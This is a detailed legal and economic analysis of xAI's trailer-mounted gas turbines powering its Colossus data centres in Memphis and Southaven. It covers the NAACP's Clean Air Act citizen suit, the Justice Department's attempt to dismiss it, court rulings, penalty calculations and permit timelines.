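If emissions match the inventory, SCR on a new turbine takes nine or ten years to pay for itself. A regulator that counts only the benefits during a turbine's temporary stay, or only those to its own residents, would therefore conclude that SCR isn't worth the money. The turbine may then move to another site, where the next regulator can reach the same conclusion. Adding SCR later is harder to justify because it costs about 25% more to install and has fewer years to pay off. Over the time the 29 turbines had left at Southaven as of October 2026, the benefits of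 adding it would have been less than 8% of the cost.

Qiang and colleagues argue that emission standards should follow a turbine from site to site. Their 30-year result supports this, but it depends on the health model. The benefit-cost ratio is above 2 with AP4 but about 0.5 with a third model, EASIUR, in which case SCR would not pay for itself even over 30 years. Counting the ammonia that escapes from the equipment lowers the main result to between 1.20 and 1.47, while counting ozone would raise it.

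The disagreement over emissions matters even more when turbines stay at a site only briefly. If the satellite estimate is right, SCR could pay for itself within two years, about as long as the temporary fleet will have been at the Southaven site.

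## The NAACP lawsuit and the Justice Department's attempt to end it

The NAACP sued xAI over its turbines on 14 April 2026, under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private parties enforce the law. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi has sued. xAI and the Justice Department each asked the court to dismiss the case, and in October Debra Brown, the chief judge of the federal court for northern Mississippi, refused both requests. She also rejected xAI's main defence, that its turbines are mobile sources. She has apparently not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, owes penalties or must switch off any turbines.

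### How a citizen suit works

Lawyers call this kind of case a citizen suit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) lists three situations in which the Act allows one:

- A company is violating an emission standard or limit. This includes running a plant without a permit that a state's plan requires.
- The EPA has failed to do something that the Act leaves it no choice about.
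- A company is building a major source of pollution without a major-source permit.

A plaintiff must give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice before suing over an emission standard. This gives the company time to comply and the state or federal government time to act. A claim about building without a major-source permit needs no notice, according to the NAACP's complaint. The NAACP could therefore have brought that claim over Southaven in 2025, but it gave notice and brought all its claims together.

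Along with the notice rule, the Act sets out the only way government enforcement can block a citizen suit. Private parties can't sue over a standard if the EPA or the state has already started its own court case over it and is "diligently prosecuting" that case. Advice to a company doesn't count, and on the Act's wording neither does a settlement made outside court. Mississippi's agreed order with xAI was such a settlement, and the state signed it more than three months after the NAACP sued.

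A court can order the company to comply, impose civil penalties, or both. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. For a single violation lasting from the arrival of the first Southaven turbines on 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026, that comes to:

456 days × $124,426 ≈ $56.7 million

The total could be higher because the NAACP alleges several violations at once, or much lower because the judge doesn't have to impose the maximum. In setting the amount, the judge considers factors including the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith and the money it saved by not complying. The penalties go to the US Treasury, not the plaintiffs, though the court can order the defendants to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs.

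The Act gives the federal government some safeguards in citizen suits. A plaintiff has to send its complaint to the Attorney General and the EPA, the government can review any settlement before the court approves it, and the EPA can join the case at any time. The Act does not expressly let the government end a citizen suit it opposes, but the Justice Department argued that the right to join includes that power.

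### From the notice to the request for an emergency halt

The NAACP sent its *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* on 13 February 2026 and filed its complaint 60 days later. It accused xAI and MZX Tech of violating Mississippi's permit requirements, the federal programme for major sources, and the standards for hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It asked the court to impose penalties, require the best available pollution controls, and stop the plant until xAI had the permits.

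Much of the NAACP's evidence came from emails between Mississippi's regulator and xAI's consultant, which recorded the turbines as they arrived. The plaintiffs added a thermal image from 31 October 2025 showing that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running. They also used the emails to argue that xAI, and not only its subsidiary MZX Tech, operated the plant. Brent Mayo, an authorised signatory for MZX Tech, had written to the regulator as a representative of xAI.

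Some news coverage confuses the Southaven plant with Colossus 1. The complaint covers 27 turbines in Southaven, but TechCrunch quoted a figure of at least 35 turbines "at the Colossus site", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That figure matches the environmental groups' count for Memphis in April 2025.

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) put the potential emissions of the 33 turbines it then knew about at 2,507 tons of NOx a year, roughly 800 more than in the complaint, because xAI had added six turbines since the notice. Those six alone could emit more than three times the threshold for a major source.

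To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that without the order it would suffer harm that money can't repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would cause the defendant, and that the order would serve the public interest. The NAACP could therefore be right about the permits and still be denied a preliminary injunction.

The court set 24 August for a hearing on the request. It gave xAI and the Justice Department, which had said it might take part, until 15 June to file motions. The hearing had not taken place by mid-October, when xAI described it as "looming".

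### The Justice Department's motion

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP, and then to dismiss it. A federal court rule lets a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has filed an answer or asked for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The department wanted a dismissal "with prejudice", which would have barred the NAACP from bringing the same claims again.

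The NAACP's lawsuit was the first citizen suit against a private defendant that the United States had joined to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

The department's main argument was that the government should control enforcement. Congress gave that job primarily to the EPA and the states, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1987 that citizen suits exist to "supplement rather than to supplant" government action. An agency often decides not to pursue a violation because it has other priorities or prefers another remedy. The department argued that a private group that sues anyway takes over the government's decision in order to collect penalties that belong to the Treasury.

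The department also relied on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President. It argued that letting the NAACP continue its suit over the government's objection would raise serious constitutional doubts, and that the court should read the Act in a way that avoids them.

The closest precedent involves the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue companies that defraud the government. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can join such a case and dismiss it even if the person who brought it objects. But that law expressly gives the government this power. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond points out in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the department was asking for an implied one in the xAI case. The NAACP was also suing in its own name, whereas someone who sues under the False Claims Act does so on the government's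 behalf and keeps a share of the money.

The motion also had a technical problem, because the Clean Air Act gives the right to join a citizen suit to the head of the EPA, and the department had filed only on behalf of the United States. In July the department added that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The NAACP asked the judge to strike the government's filing. The department replied that this request "falls woefully short" of the standard (MLex, *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit*, 2026).

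### Grok and national security

The department attached a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley made these claims:

- Grok is one of four proprietary frontier models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks.
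- The government version has features that no other frontier model offers.
- During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Grok helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. They used it through Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software.
- If a shortage of energy or spare computing power kept the Pentagon from deploying and upgrading the model, many of its tools would suffer.

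This is good evidence that the military uses Grok for important work, but weaker evidence that it needs the Southaven turbines. The passages the department quotes are mostly about upgrades and future operations, and they don't give the share of Colossus 2 that serves the Pentagon. xAI also rents much of its computing power to other AI companies, so in a shortage it might be able to put military work first, although it would probably have to break or renegotiate contracts.

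A complete halt would still be serious because Colossus 2 gets no power from the utility. With the turbines off, it would depend on its batteries and whatever permanent turbines xAI had ready. Colossus 1 is connected to the utility, but xAI has rented all of it out.

Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves sent the court a letter supporting xAI. He warned of "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment there, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Most of that money is for a data centre that xAI announced in January 2026, so the figure overstates the investment that depends on the temporary turbines.

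The plaintiffs' lawyers rejected the security argument. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's enforcement director, called the motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" in the group's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*.

The Justice Department told Judge Brown that she did not need to weigh its reasons for seeking dismissal. It argued that a court has "no adjudicatory role" once a plaintiff exercises a right to dismiss a case. Brown later agreed that national security was irrelevant to the motion, but ruled that the department had no right to dismiss the case.

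National security matters more to the preliminary injunction, because the judge has to consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant it. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, ruling that the need for realistic exercises outweighed the possible harm to marine mammals. xAI can argue that the same reasoning applies to Grok. The comparison is imperfect because the Navy was running its own exercises, while xAI is a supplier with many other customers.

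### The appeal and the order of 19 October

Brown told the parties in a telephone conference in August that she intended to refuse the dismissal. Before she issued a written order, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. It argued that the delay amounted to a "constructive denial" of its right to join the case, and asked the appeals court to pause all proceedings.

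xAI filed a brief in support on 12 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company wrote that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a current conflict, which it did not name. It predicted that an injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function", cost the company billions of dollars and affect hundreds of millions of users of Grok and other companies' models. It named Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models that the Southaven facilities support.

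*Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case. In her written order of 19 October, Brown let the government join the lawsuit but did not let it end the NAACP's case. She called the appeal premature because her remarks in August had not been a ruling.

Brown relied on the structure of the Clean Air Act. Congress wanted people to be able to sue when regulators decline to enforce the law, and it specified that the government can block such suits by bringing its own case and diligently prosecuting it. The EPA had brought no case against xAI. The EPA's leading role in enforcement does not give the government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation", Brown wrote, as quoted in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026).

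This reading is convincing. If the government could stop any citizen suit by objecting, it would rarely need to block one by bringing its own case, and the requirement to prosecute diligently would lose most of its purpose.

In 1990 Congress considered and rejected an amendment to the Act that would have let the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. Brown concluded that this showed at most that some members of Congress in 1990 believed the existing law didn't provide that power.

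Brown had given the government until 23 October to file a pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. On that day the government filed a crossclaim, which is a claim against another party on the same side of a lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the NAACP's case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to award the government costs. Headlines saying the Trump administration had sued the NAACP were technically right, but the government did not seek damages.

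The crossclaim repeats an argument that Brown rejected four days earlier, so the government is unlikely to win it in her court. Its main use is probably to get a formal judgment that the government can appeal.

### The ruling of 30 October

xAI had filed its own motion to dismiss in June. The NAACP's opposition, in MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026), accused the company of trying to write its own rules of compliance. Brown denied the motion on 30 October, after considering four main issues.

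xAI argued that the NAACP can't sue on behalf of its members, Route Fifty reported. The argument probably relies on the wording of the Act, which lets a person sue "on his own behalf". The NAACP had described several members who live near the plant. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Another household, about five and a half miles away, includes a person who has been hospitalized for breathing problems. The household uses its garden less and invites relatives over less often. Brown ruled that the plaintiffs have statutory standing, meaning that the Act allows them to sue.

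Brown ruled that the turbines do not qualify for the mobile-source exemption in Mississippi's plan. She relied on federal rules that the plan adopts, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. In this case, the ruling removes the legal basis for the letter that Mississippi's regulator sent xAI in July 2025. It also contradicts the agreed order's statement that the turbines had not violated the state's permit rules.

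**The state's letter.** Brown accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but did not consider the court bound by it. Because Mississippi's plan is also federal law, a federal court can interpret the plan independently. The state's view may still help explain why xAI acted as it did.

xAI argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law, and Congress can't give this power to private groups. Brown disagreed, reasoning that people who bring these suits act in their own name and seek penalties that help repair their own injuries, so they "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". The penalties go to the Treasury, but in 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that such penalties can help plaintiffs by deterring further pollution.

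The constitutional ruling is probably the part most at risk on appeal. The Supreme Court left the executive-power question open in 2000, and in 2025 it declined to hear two cases that raised it. An appeal in the xAI case would go to the Fifth Circuit, where several judges raised related concerns in 2024 when they dissented in a citizen suit against ExxonMobil. One of them, Edith Jones, wrote that the Act allows such suits only with the consent of the governing authorities.

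Losing that argument would affect far more than the xAI case. Nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen-suit provision, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. If higher courts struck down these provisions or let the government veto each suit, Brown's ruling on mobile sources would be of little use to the NAACP, because only governments could act on it. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi has tried to.

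### The case for xAI

xAI's best argument is that it asked first, and brought in turbines only once its regulator had told it in writing that it needed no permit. The regulator never withdrew that answer, and Shelby County's health department, whose lawyer said the EPA agreed, had reached the same conclusion in Memphis. If a private group can sue a company for following such advice, a company can't safely rely on its own regulator.

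The company also argues that the turbines do limited harm and will soon be gone. It told the Fifth Circuit that the EPA classes the area as meeting federal standards for ozone, NO2 and fine particles, and that monitoring and expert modelling show the turbines have not broken those standards and won't. It called the turbines "truly temporary", saying that an enforceable state order sets a retirement date for each one and that nearly a dozen had already been shut down and removed.

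These points are stronger arguments against an emergency halt than against liability. A company needs a major-source permit if its plant could emit enough pollution, even if the surrounding air meets the standards. The monitoring evidence for NO2 is also limited because regulators have no ground-level monitor in the hotspot.

The regulator's letter is also a weak defence to liability. Under Mississippi's rules, even a permit does not protect its holder from liability for violating other state or federal air rules, so a letter exempting a company from needing a permit can hardly protect it more than a permit would.

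The letter could matter more when the judge considers penalties, because she can take good faith into account. xAI's case for good faith is much stronger for 2025 than for 2026. The NAACP threatened to sue over the Memphis turbines in June 2025, so xAI knew that others read the law differently, but it had a regulator's written approval and the EPA had not yet published its view. xAI brought in 42 more turbines after mid-February 2026, by which time the EPA had stated that even portable turbines were stationary sources and xAI had received the NAACP's notice about Southaven.

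### What the court has yet to decide

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can the NAACP sue? | Yes |
| Does the mobile-source exemption cover the turbines? | No |
| Are citizen suits under the Act constitutional? | Yes, according to Brown |
| Can the federal government end the suit by objecting? | No, but the crossclaim raises the question again |
| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | Apparently undecided |
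| Must xAI stop the turbines while the case continues? | Apparently undecided |
| Does xAI owe penalties, and how much? | Apparently undecided |

Earthjustice's list of developments in the case included no ruling after 30 October when it was last archived on 22 November. By then, the plaintiffs' request for an emergency halt had been pending for more than six months.

The NAACP still has to prove its facts, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The main points should not be very difficult to prove, since the state's own inventory lists the turbines and their arrival dates, and xAI has argued that it didn't need permits, not that it had them. xAI can still dispute how much the turbines could emit and whether the parent company, as well as MZX Tech, operated them. Without the mobile-source defence, xAI would probably lose at least on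 the claim that it lacked state permits.

xAI normally can't appeal the denial of its motion until the case ends, unless it gets special permission. A preliminary injunction would be different, because the losing side could appeal that decision immediately. The Fifth Circuit could then suspend the order while it considered the appeal, so even a win for the NAACP might not stop the turbines straight away.

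The last trailer-mounted turbine has to stop by 14 July 2027. After that, there may be nothing left for an injunction to shut down, but the claim for penalties should survive because the court could still penalise xAI for the days it ran the plant without permits.

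## How long construction took and how long oversight took

xAI's turbines had been at Southaven for about 15 months when Judge Brown rejected the mobile-source exemption on 30 October 2026. In Memphis, the county granted a permit about 13 months after the first turbines appeared. xAI took about six weeks in Memphis, and two to three months at Southaven, to get from the first turbine to a working cluster.

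| Event | Colossus 1, Memphis | Southaven plant |
|---|---|---|
| First known turbine | 12 June 2024 (day 0) | 1 August 2025 (day 0) |
| First training | 22 July 2024 (day 40) | October 2025 (days 61 to 91) |
| First formal complaint | 26 August 2024 (day 75) | 13 February 2026 (day 196) |
| Permit | 2 July 2025 (day 385) | 10 March 2026 (day 221) |
| Agreed order | None | 30 July 2026 (day 363) |
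| First court ruling on the exemption | None | 30 October 2026 (day 455) |

The two longest gaps work out as follows:

Memphis: 365 days to 12 June 2025 + 20 = 385 days, or 12.6 months

Southaven: 365 days to 1 August 2026 + 90 = 455 days, or 14.9 months

Some of these dates are uncertain. The Memphis count starts from a satellite image that already showed 16 turbines. They could have arrived at any time after site work began on 24 April, so the permit may have taken up to 434 days. The Southaven start date is more certain because it comes from the state's inventory. The October date for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's estimate of when the first cluster began operating, and no one has published the date of the first training run.

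The complaint dates are also upper bounds, since people may have complained earlier. In Memphis, residents objected to the project in June 2024, and lawyers requested the county's records in July. For Southaven, the table uses the date of the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), but the plaintiffs had thermal images of the plant from October 2025 and may well have complained to the state before February.

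Mississippi's permit came sooner, but the two permits are not equivalent because Mississippi's covered 41 permanent turbines and none of the trailer-mounted turbines running at the time.

### Where the time went

The 455 days at Southaven divide into three parts:

196 days before notice + 60 days of notice + 199 days in court = 455 days

The court took 199 days, less than half of the total. That is not long for a contested federal case in which the government tried to intervene. The plaintiffs could have sued sooner, because their claim about building without a major-source permit required no advance notice. If they had sued on the day the first turbines arrived and the court had moved at the same pace, the ruling would have come in mid-February 2026, when the site had 27 turbines instead of 68. That assumption is generous, because they needed time to gather evidence and the EPA did not publish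 its view of portable turbines until January.

In Memphis, about seven of the 13 months passed before xAI applied for a permit, and the county's review of the application took five to six months. Wittenberg reported that environmental groups wanted the county to shut xAI down and fine it for the whole period since June 2024.

### Was the procedure too slow?

The regulators were fairly quick by the standard of the Clean Air Act, which allows a year for a major-source application. Shelby County took five to six months and Mississippi about seven.

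Even so, xAI can fit out a data centre in four months, so a seven-month procedure does explain why it looked for a way around it. The length of the procedure also explains some of the delay in challenging the turbines. The Memphis board took five months to hear the appeal against xAI's permit, and by then the temporary turbines had gone. At Southaven, the request for an emergency halt had been pending for 200 days by 22 November.

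A slow permit process should delay the company rather than burden the people living beside its plant. If xAI had had to wait for a permit, a longer review would have delayed the turbines, so the length of the review can't explain why they ran while it was under way.

Nor were the agencies slow at everything. Mississippi answered xAI's question about the turbines in four days.

### A category that skipped the permit

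Both regulators treated trailer-mounted turbines as mobile or nonroad sources, and this classification explains more of the record than anything else. They relied on it to let the temporary turbines run and to ignore them when reviewing the permanent ones. It also meant that officials in both places had no violation to investigate.

It also explains why two agencies behaved similarly even though they were in different states, with different politics and different people exposed to the exhaust. If the county's lawyer was right about the EPA's advice, the Memphis officials made a legal mistake in good faith and with federal encouragement.

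But the category has a limit of about 12 months, and it doesn't explain what happened when turbines reached that limit. Shelby County left open whether any turbines had stayed too long. Mississippi let 15 turbines stay past the limit, although Rozier reported that the exemption was "contingent" on it. A regulator that was simply applying its category would have required permits for those 15 turbines or told xAI to switch them off.

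The category also explains little about the federal government's conduct after January 2026. The EPA had the power to sue, and its new rule supported a lawsuit. The NAACP called the rule a "clear rebuke" of local leaders' arguments.

### Officials who did not want to act

The EPA is the clearest case of an agency that chose not to use its powers. It brought no action against xAI, and five months after the EPA published its rule, the Justice Department asked the court to end the only lawsuit that would have enforced the rule.

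Mississippi's leaders also took xAI's side. Governor Reeves urged the judge to "protect these vital state and national interests", according to IBTimes UK. The state has argued that the NAACP's suit threatens its ability to regulate Mississippi's environment, Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. The argument is partly a serious one about federalism, because companies and residents both need to know whose interpretation of a state plan counts, but accepting it would leave enforcement to an agency that had decided there was nothing to enforce.

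The evidence of political influence on the permanent plant's permit is weaker. An xAI official discussed the Southaven project at the White House a week before Mississippi approved it, according to *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026). But the application had been under review since the previous August and the public hearing had already taken place, so approval could easily have come that week anyway.

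Other events don't fit the idea that officials were protecting xAI. Shelby County eventually set a NOx limit of 2 ppm, far below the national standard for turbines of that size. Mississippi issued two notices of violation over the runoff permits. The EPA's January rule undercut xAI's legal position, though the administration that wrote it later defended the company in court.

Local officials most likely believed the exemption applied at first, then became reluctant to abandon it once a large project relied on it. The exemption is enough to explain what the regulators did up to early 2026. Reluctance better explains the extensions in Mississippi and the EPA's inaction.

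Citizen suits exist for this situation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig predicted that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sometimes enforce the Act even when a state agency has approved the project. The October rulings confirmed this, at least for now.

### Would the penalties have deterred xAI?

Over a year, the maximum civil penalty comes to:

$124,426 × 365 ≈ $45.4 million

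$45.4 million × 27 turbines ≈ $1.23 billion

The first figure counts the plant as a single violation. The second counts each turbine separately, with each running without a permit for the whole year. The 495 megawatts of turbines in the lawsuit could support $5.0 billion to $5.9 billion of yearly revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt.

That revenue figure holds only if every megawatt reaches a data centre that sells all its computing. In October 2025, the first cluster at Colossus 2 drew only 210 megawatts, which would bring in $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion at the same rate. The table gives the maximum penalty as a share of revenue in both cases.

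| How the court counts | Maximum per year | Share of revenue, 495 MW | Share of revenue, 210 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $45 million | 0.8% to 0.9% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| Three violations | $136 million | 2.3% to 2.8% | 5.4% to 6.5% |
| One for each of 27 turbines | $1.23 billion | 21% to 25% | 49% to 58% |

The middle row is a rough guide to the NAACP's case, which alleges three kinds of violation. Counting each turbine separately would be harder to justify for the major-source claim, because the plaintiffs themselves argue that the turbines together form one source.

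A penalty of $1.23 billion could exceed a year's profit from the site. But xAI had committed to buying the chips whether or not the turbines had permits, so in deciding whether to wait, it would have compared the penalty with the lost revenue minus the fairly small cost of running the site.

Judges rarely impose the maximum. The Clean Air Act requires them to weigh the seriousness and duration of the violation, the money the company saved, its size, good faith and compliance history, and the penalty's effect on its business. Some judges start from the maximum and reduce it, while others start from the company's economic gain and adjust upwards.

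In 2021 a federal judge ordered ExxonMobil to pay $14.25 million in a citizen suit over its complex in Baytown, Texas. The penalty covered 3,651 days of violations, which works out to about $3,900 a day. That was 10% to 16% of the maximum, which was between $25,000 and $37,500 a day at the time of the violations. The same share of the maximum penalty for a single violation at Southaven would be $5 million to $7 million a year.

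A judge who starts from xAI's economic gain could reach a similar figure. Courts usually measure this gain as the cost of compliance that a company avoided or put off. Thirteen of the 27 turbines had no SCR. At the prices Qiang and colleagues used, equipping them would have cost about $43 million, plus $2.4 million a year to run. If money costs 7% a year, then delaying the purchase for a year saved xAI:

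0.07 × $43 million + $2.4 million ≈ $5.4 million

If the judge instead counted the profit from starting the data centre early, the gain could be hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the statutory maximum would limit the penalty. The company's size is also a reason for a higher penalty. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 share sale, according to Gaffney, about 1,650 times the yearly maximum for one violation.

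Low penalties can explain why xAI added 42 turbines after the NAACP's February 2026 notice. They explain much less about the regulators, who never tried to impose one. They also don't explain why xAI asked Mississippi for written approval before it started or fitted SCR to half of its first 27 turbines, since a company with no fear of the law would have had less reason to do either.

A fine can also deter violations when it is smaller than the profit from them. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Much of the effect was on mills that had not been fined, apparently because their managers took the regulator more seriously. xAI, by contrast, ran turbines in Memphis for a year without being fined, and then did the same in Southaven.

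xAI had more to fear from an order to stop. At 495 megawatts, a day without power would cost $14 million to $16 million in revenue, more than 100 times the daily penalty for one violation. This threat depends on how likely a judge is to issue the order, and that becomes less likely as more people come to rely on the plant.

The penalty looks small except when compared with the estimated health damage. Qiang and colleagues put the damage from the much larger 2026 fleet at about $49 million a year, close to the yearly maximum penalty for a single violation. If the higher satellite estimate of emissions is right, the damage would be nearer $200 million. A maximum penalty could therefore come fairly close to the estimated harm and still be a minor expense for xAI. This is one reason the Act requires permits and pollution controls instead of only charging companies for the damage they do.

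### Why a running plant is harder to stop

A company that applies for a permit has to show that its plant will meet the rules, and it can't build until the regulator agrees, so every month of delay costs it money. Once a plant is running without a permit, its opponents have to persuade a judge to stop it. Delay then helps the company, because the plant keeps running until they succeed.

The judge also has to weigh harms that didn't exist before the plant started. By October 2026 other companies' models depended on the site, and xAI's brief to the appeals court listed the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) as a customer that "deploys Grok for active military operations", according to Bot Mutiny. Most of these dependencies arose while the turbines' legality was in dispute, and some after the NAACP had sued.

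Jobs matter less here than at a factory because data centres employ relatively few people once built. Investors have more at stake. The lender to the Stateline joint venture, for example, depends on rent from operating turbines.

In a similar case, the Navy had been dropping ordnance into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water pollution permit it needed. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue in the meantime, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that judges may do this. xAI could ask for the same treatment. The NAACP could reply that xAI has sought permits only for its permanent turbines, and that it is a private company with other customers.

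Courts sometimes stop projects that have already cost a great deal of money. In 1978 the Supreme Court blocked the TVA's nearly finished Tellico Dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the following year, and the TVA completed it. The episode suggests that a project with enough political support may go ahead even after a final court ruling against it.

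Short of a complete halt, Judge Brown could also order xAI to run its cleanest turbines first, fit SCR to those that will stay longest, or shut the plant down in stages as permanent turbines replace the trailers. In June 2026 the fleet produced about 40% of its potential output, so some of the dirtiest turbines could probably have been shut down without reducing computing.

### Pollution at state borders

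Economists have long suspected that governments regulate pollution less strictly when it drifts into someone else's territory. According to a court opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter, an upwind state gains from the industry "without bearing all the costs".

Several studies that Qiang and colleagues cite found evidence for this. Eric Helland and Andrew Whitford reported in 2003 that American factories release more toxic pollution in counties on a state border than in other counties. In 2017 James Monogan, David Konisky and Neal Woods found that major air polluters are more likely than other industrial sites to be near a state's downwind border. Hilary Sigman's 2005 study is perhaps the closest to the Southaven case because it looked at states that run a federal programme themselves. It found that water quality downstream of states that enforced the Clean Water Act was about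 4% worse than it would otherwise have been.

Southaven fits the pattern, since Mississippi approved the turbines and received the investment, while most of the people in the NO2 hotspot and most of the estimated deaths are in other states. Memphis is a strong counterexample, because Shelby County exempted the same kind of turbine when the nearest people exposed were its own residents. The border may have made Mississippi more willing to extend the exemption, but it can't be the main reason either regulator granted one.

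The long-range harm would also cross state lines from almost any site. According to Qiang and colleagues, about 70% of the deaths caused by air pollution from American power generation occur outside the state that emits it. They also modelled a fleet like xAI's at other data centre sites, some 125 to 200 kilometres from a state line. At most about 52% of the damage stayed within the state, and in the second health model less than 30% did. Moving the Southaven plant farther from the state line would have spared south Memphis the hotspot, but much of the damage from fine particles would still have reached other states.

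The Clean Air Act has remedies for pollution that crosses state lines, but Congress designed them for permanent sources. A downwind state can petition the EPA to act against a specific polluter. The EPA took about two years to decide petitions from Delaware and Maryland. If Tennessee had filed one on the day the first Southaven turbines arrived, a decision at that pace would come around 1 August 2027, two weeks after the last trailer-mounted turbine is due to stop running.

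The EPA can also require a state to change its implementation plan, which takes longer. The agency has six months to decide whether a state's plan is complete, 12 more months to approve or reject it, and up to two years after finding it inadequate to write a federal replacement, as the Fifth Circuit (2025) explained. Together, these steps can take up to three and a half years.

Late enforcement worked better against older kinds of power plant. In 1999 the federal government sued American Electric Power, a large utility, for modifying coal plants without the required permits. The company settled eight years later, paying a $15 million penalty and agreeing to install pollution controls worth about $4.6 billion. The controls still did a lot of good because many of the plants had years left to run. A trailer-mounted turbine may be moved to another state long before such a case is settled.

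### The argument that the system worked, late

Defenders of the existing rules can cite a good deal of evidence. Within about 14 months of the first turbines arriving in Memphis, the temporary ones were gone and the rest had strict limits. The permanent plant at Southaven has a strict permit, and every trailer there must stop operating by a set date. A federal judge rejected the exemption, and xAI may still have to pay penalties.

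The rulings could also speed up the next case. Companies and regulators in other states now have the EPA's written position and a court decision against the exemption. If both stand, another developer will find it much harder to argue that it didn't know it needed a permit.

This is a fair account of how the law developed, but oversight had less effect on the turbines than the account suggests. In both Memphis and Southaven, xAI had the power it wanted for as long as it needed it most. xAI removed the temporary turbines in Memphis after the site received its full initial supply of grid power, and Shelby County had not ordered it to do so. The Southaven deadlines depend mainly on when each turbine arrived and when its permanent replacement would be ready.

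The delay also allowed the problem to grow, and later penalties cannot undo people's exposure to the pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP estimated that the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. By the October ruling, the alleged figures were over 5,000 tons and 47 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

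The last turbine is due to stop on day 712, so even an order halting the turbines on the day of the ruling would have prevented the final 257 days of operation. An order halting them on day 199, the earliest date in the more optimistic timetable, would have prevented 513 days of operation and the expansion from 27 turbines to 68.

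## Whether the cluster could have been built as fast with permits

xAI could probably have opened both clusters on permitted turbines two to three months later than it did, if it had applied as soon as it had the sites. Bringing Colossus 2 to nearly a gigawatt by June 2026 would have been much harder, because that expansion ran on turbines without SCR while the permanent ones were late.

### What an early application would have cost

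The estimate below assumes that xAI applied for one permit when it started site work in Memphis and another when it bought the Whitehaven warehouse. It also assumes that each review would have taken as long as the real one, and that crews would have needed the same time as they did to get from the first turbine to a working cluster.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 1 May 2024 | 7 March 2025 |
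| Review | 5 to 6 months | 7 months |
| Permit | 1 October to 1 November 2024 | 7 October 2025 |
| Time to connect turbines | About 40 days | 61 to 91 days |
| Cluster running on turbines | Mid-November to mid-December 2024 | Early December 2025 to early January 2026 |
| What actually happened | 100,000 GPUs online by 2 September 2024 | First cluster running in October 2025 |

The delay would have been 10 to 14 weeks in Memphis, where the grid could have run about 32,000 GPUs in the meantime. It would have been 67 days at Colossus 2, which had no grid supply. At Cleanview's rate, 67 days without a 210-megawatt cluster would cost about $390 million to $460 million in revenue.

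These dates are optimistic because they assume that xAI had a finished plant design on the first day and that no appeal delayed the permit. But xAI could have asked for a simpler permit. At 0.35 tons of NOx per megawatt, the rate in both regulators' permits, a plant reaches the 250-ton threshold for a major source only at about 710 megawatts. With SCR and binding limits, the power plant for the first cluster at Colossus 2 could have qualified as a minor source, provided that its carbon monoxide and formaldehyde emissions stayed below their own thresholds.

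### Turbines with SCR were available, but not enough of them

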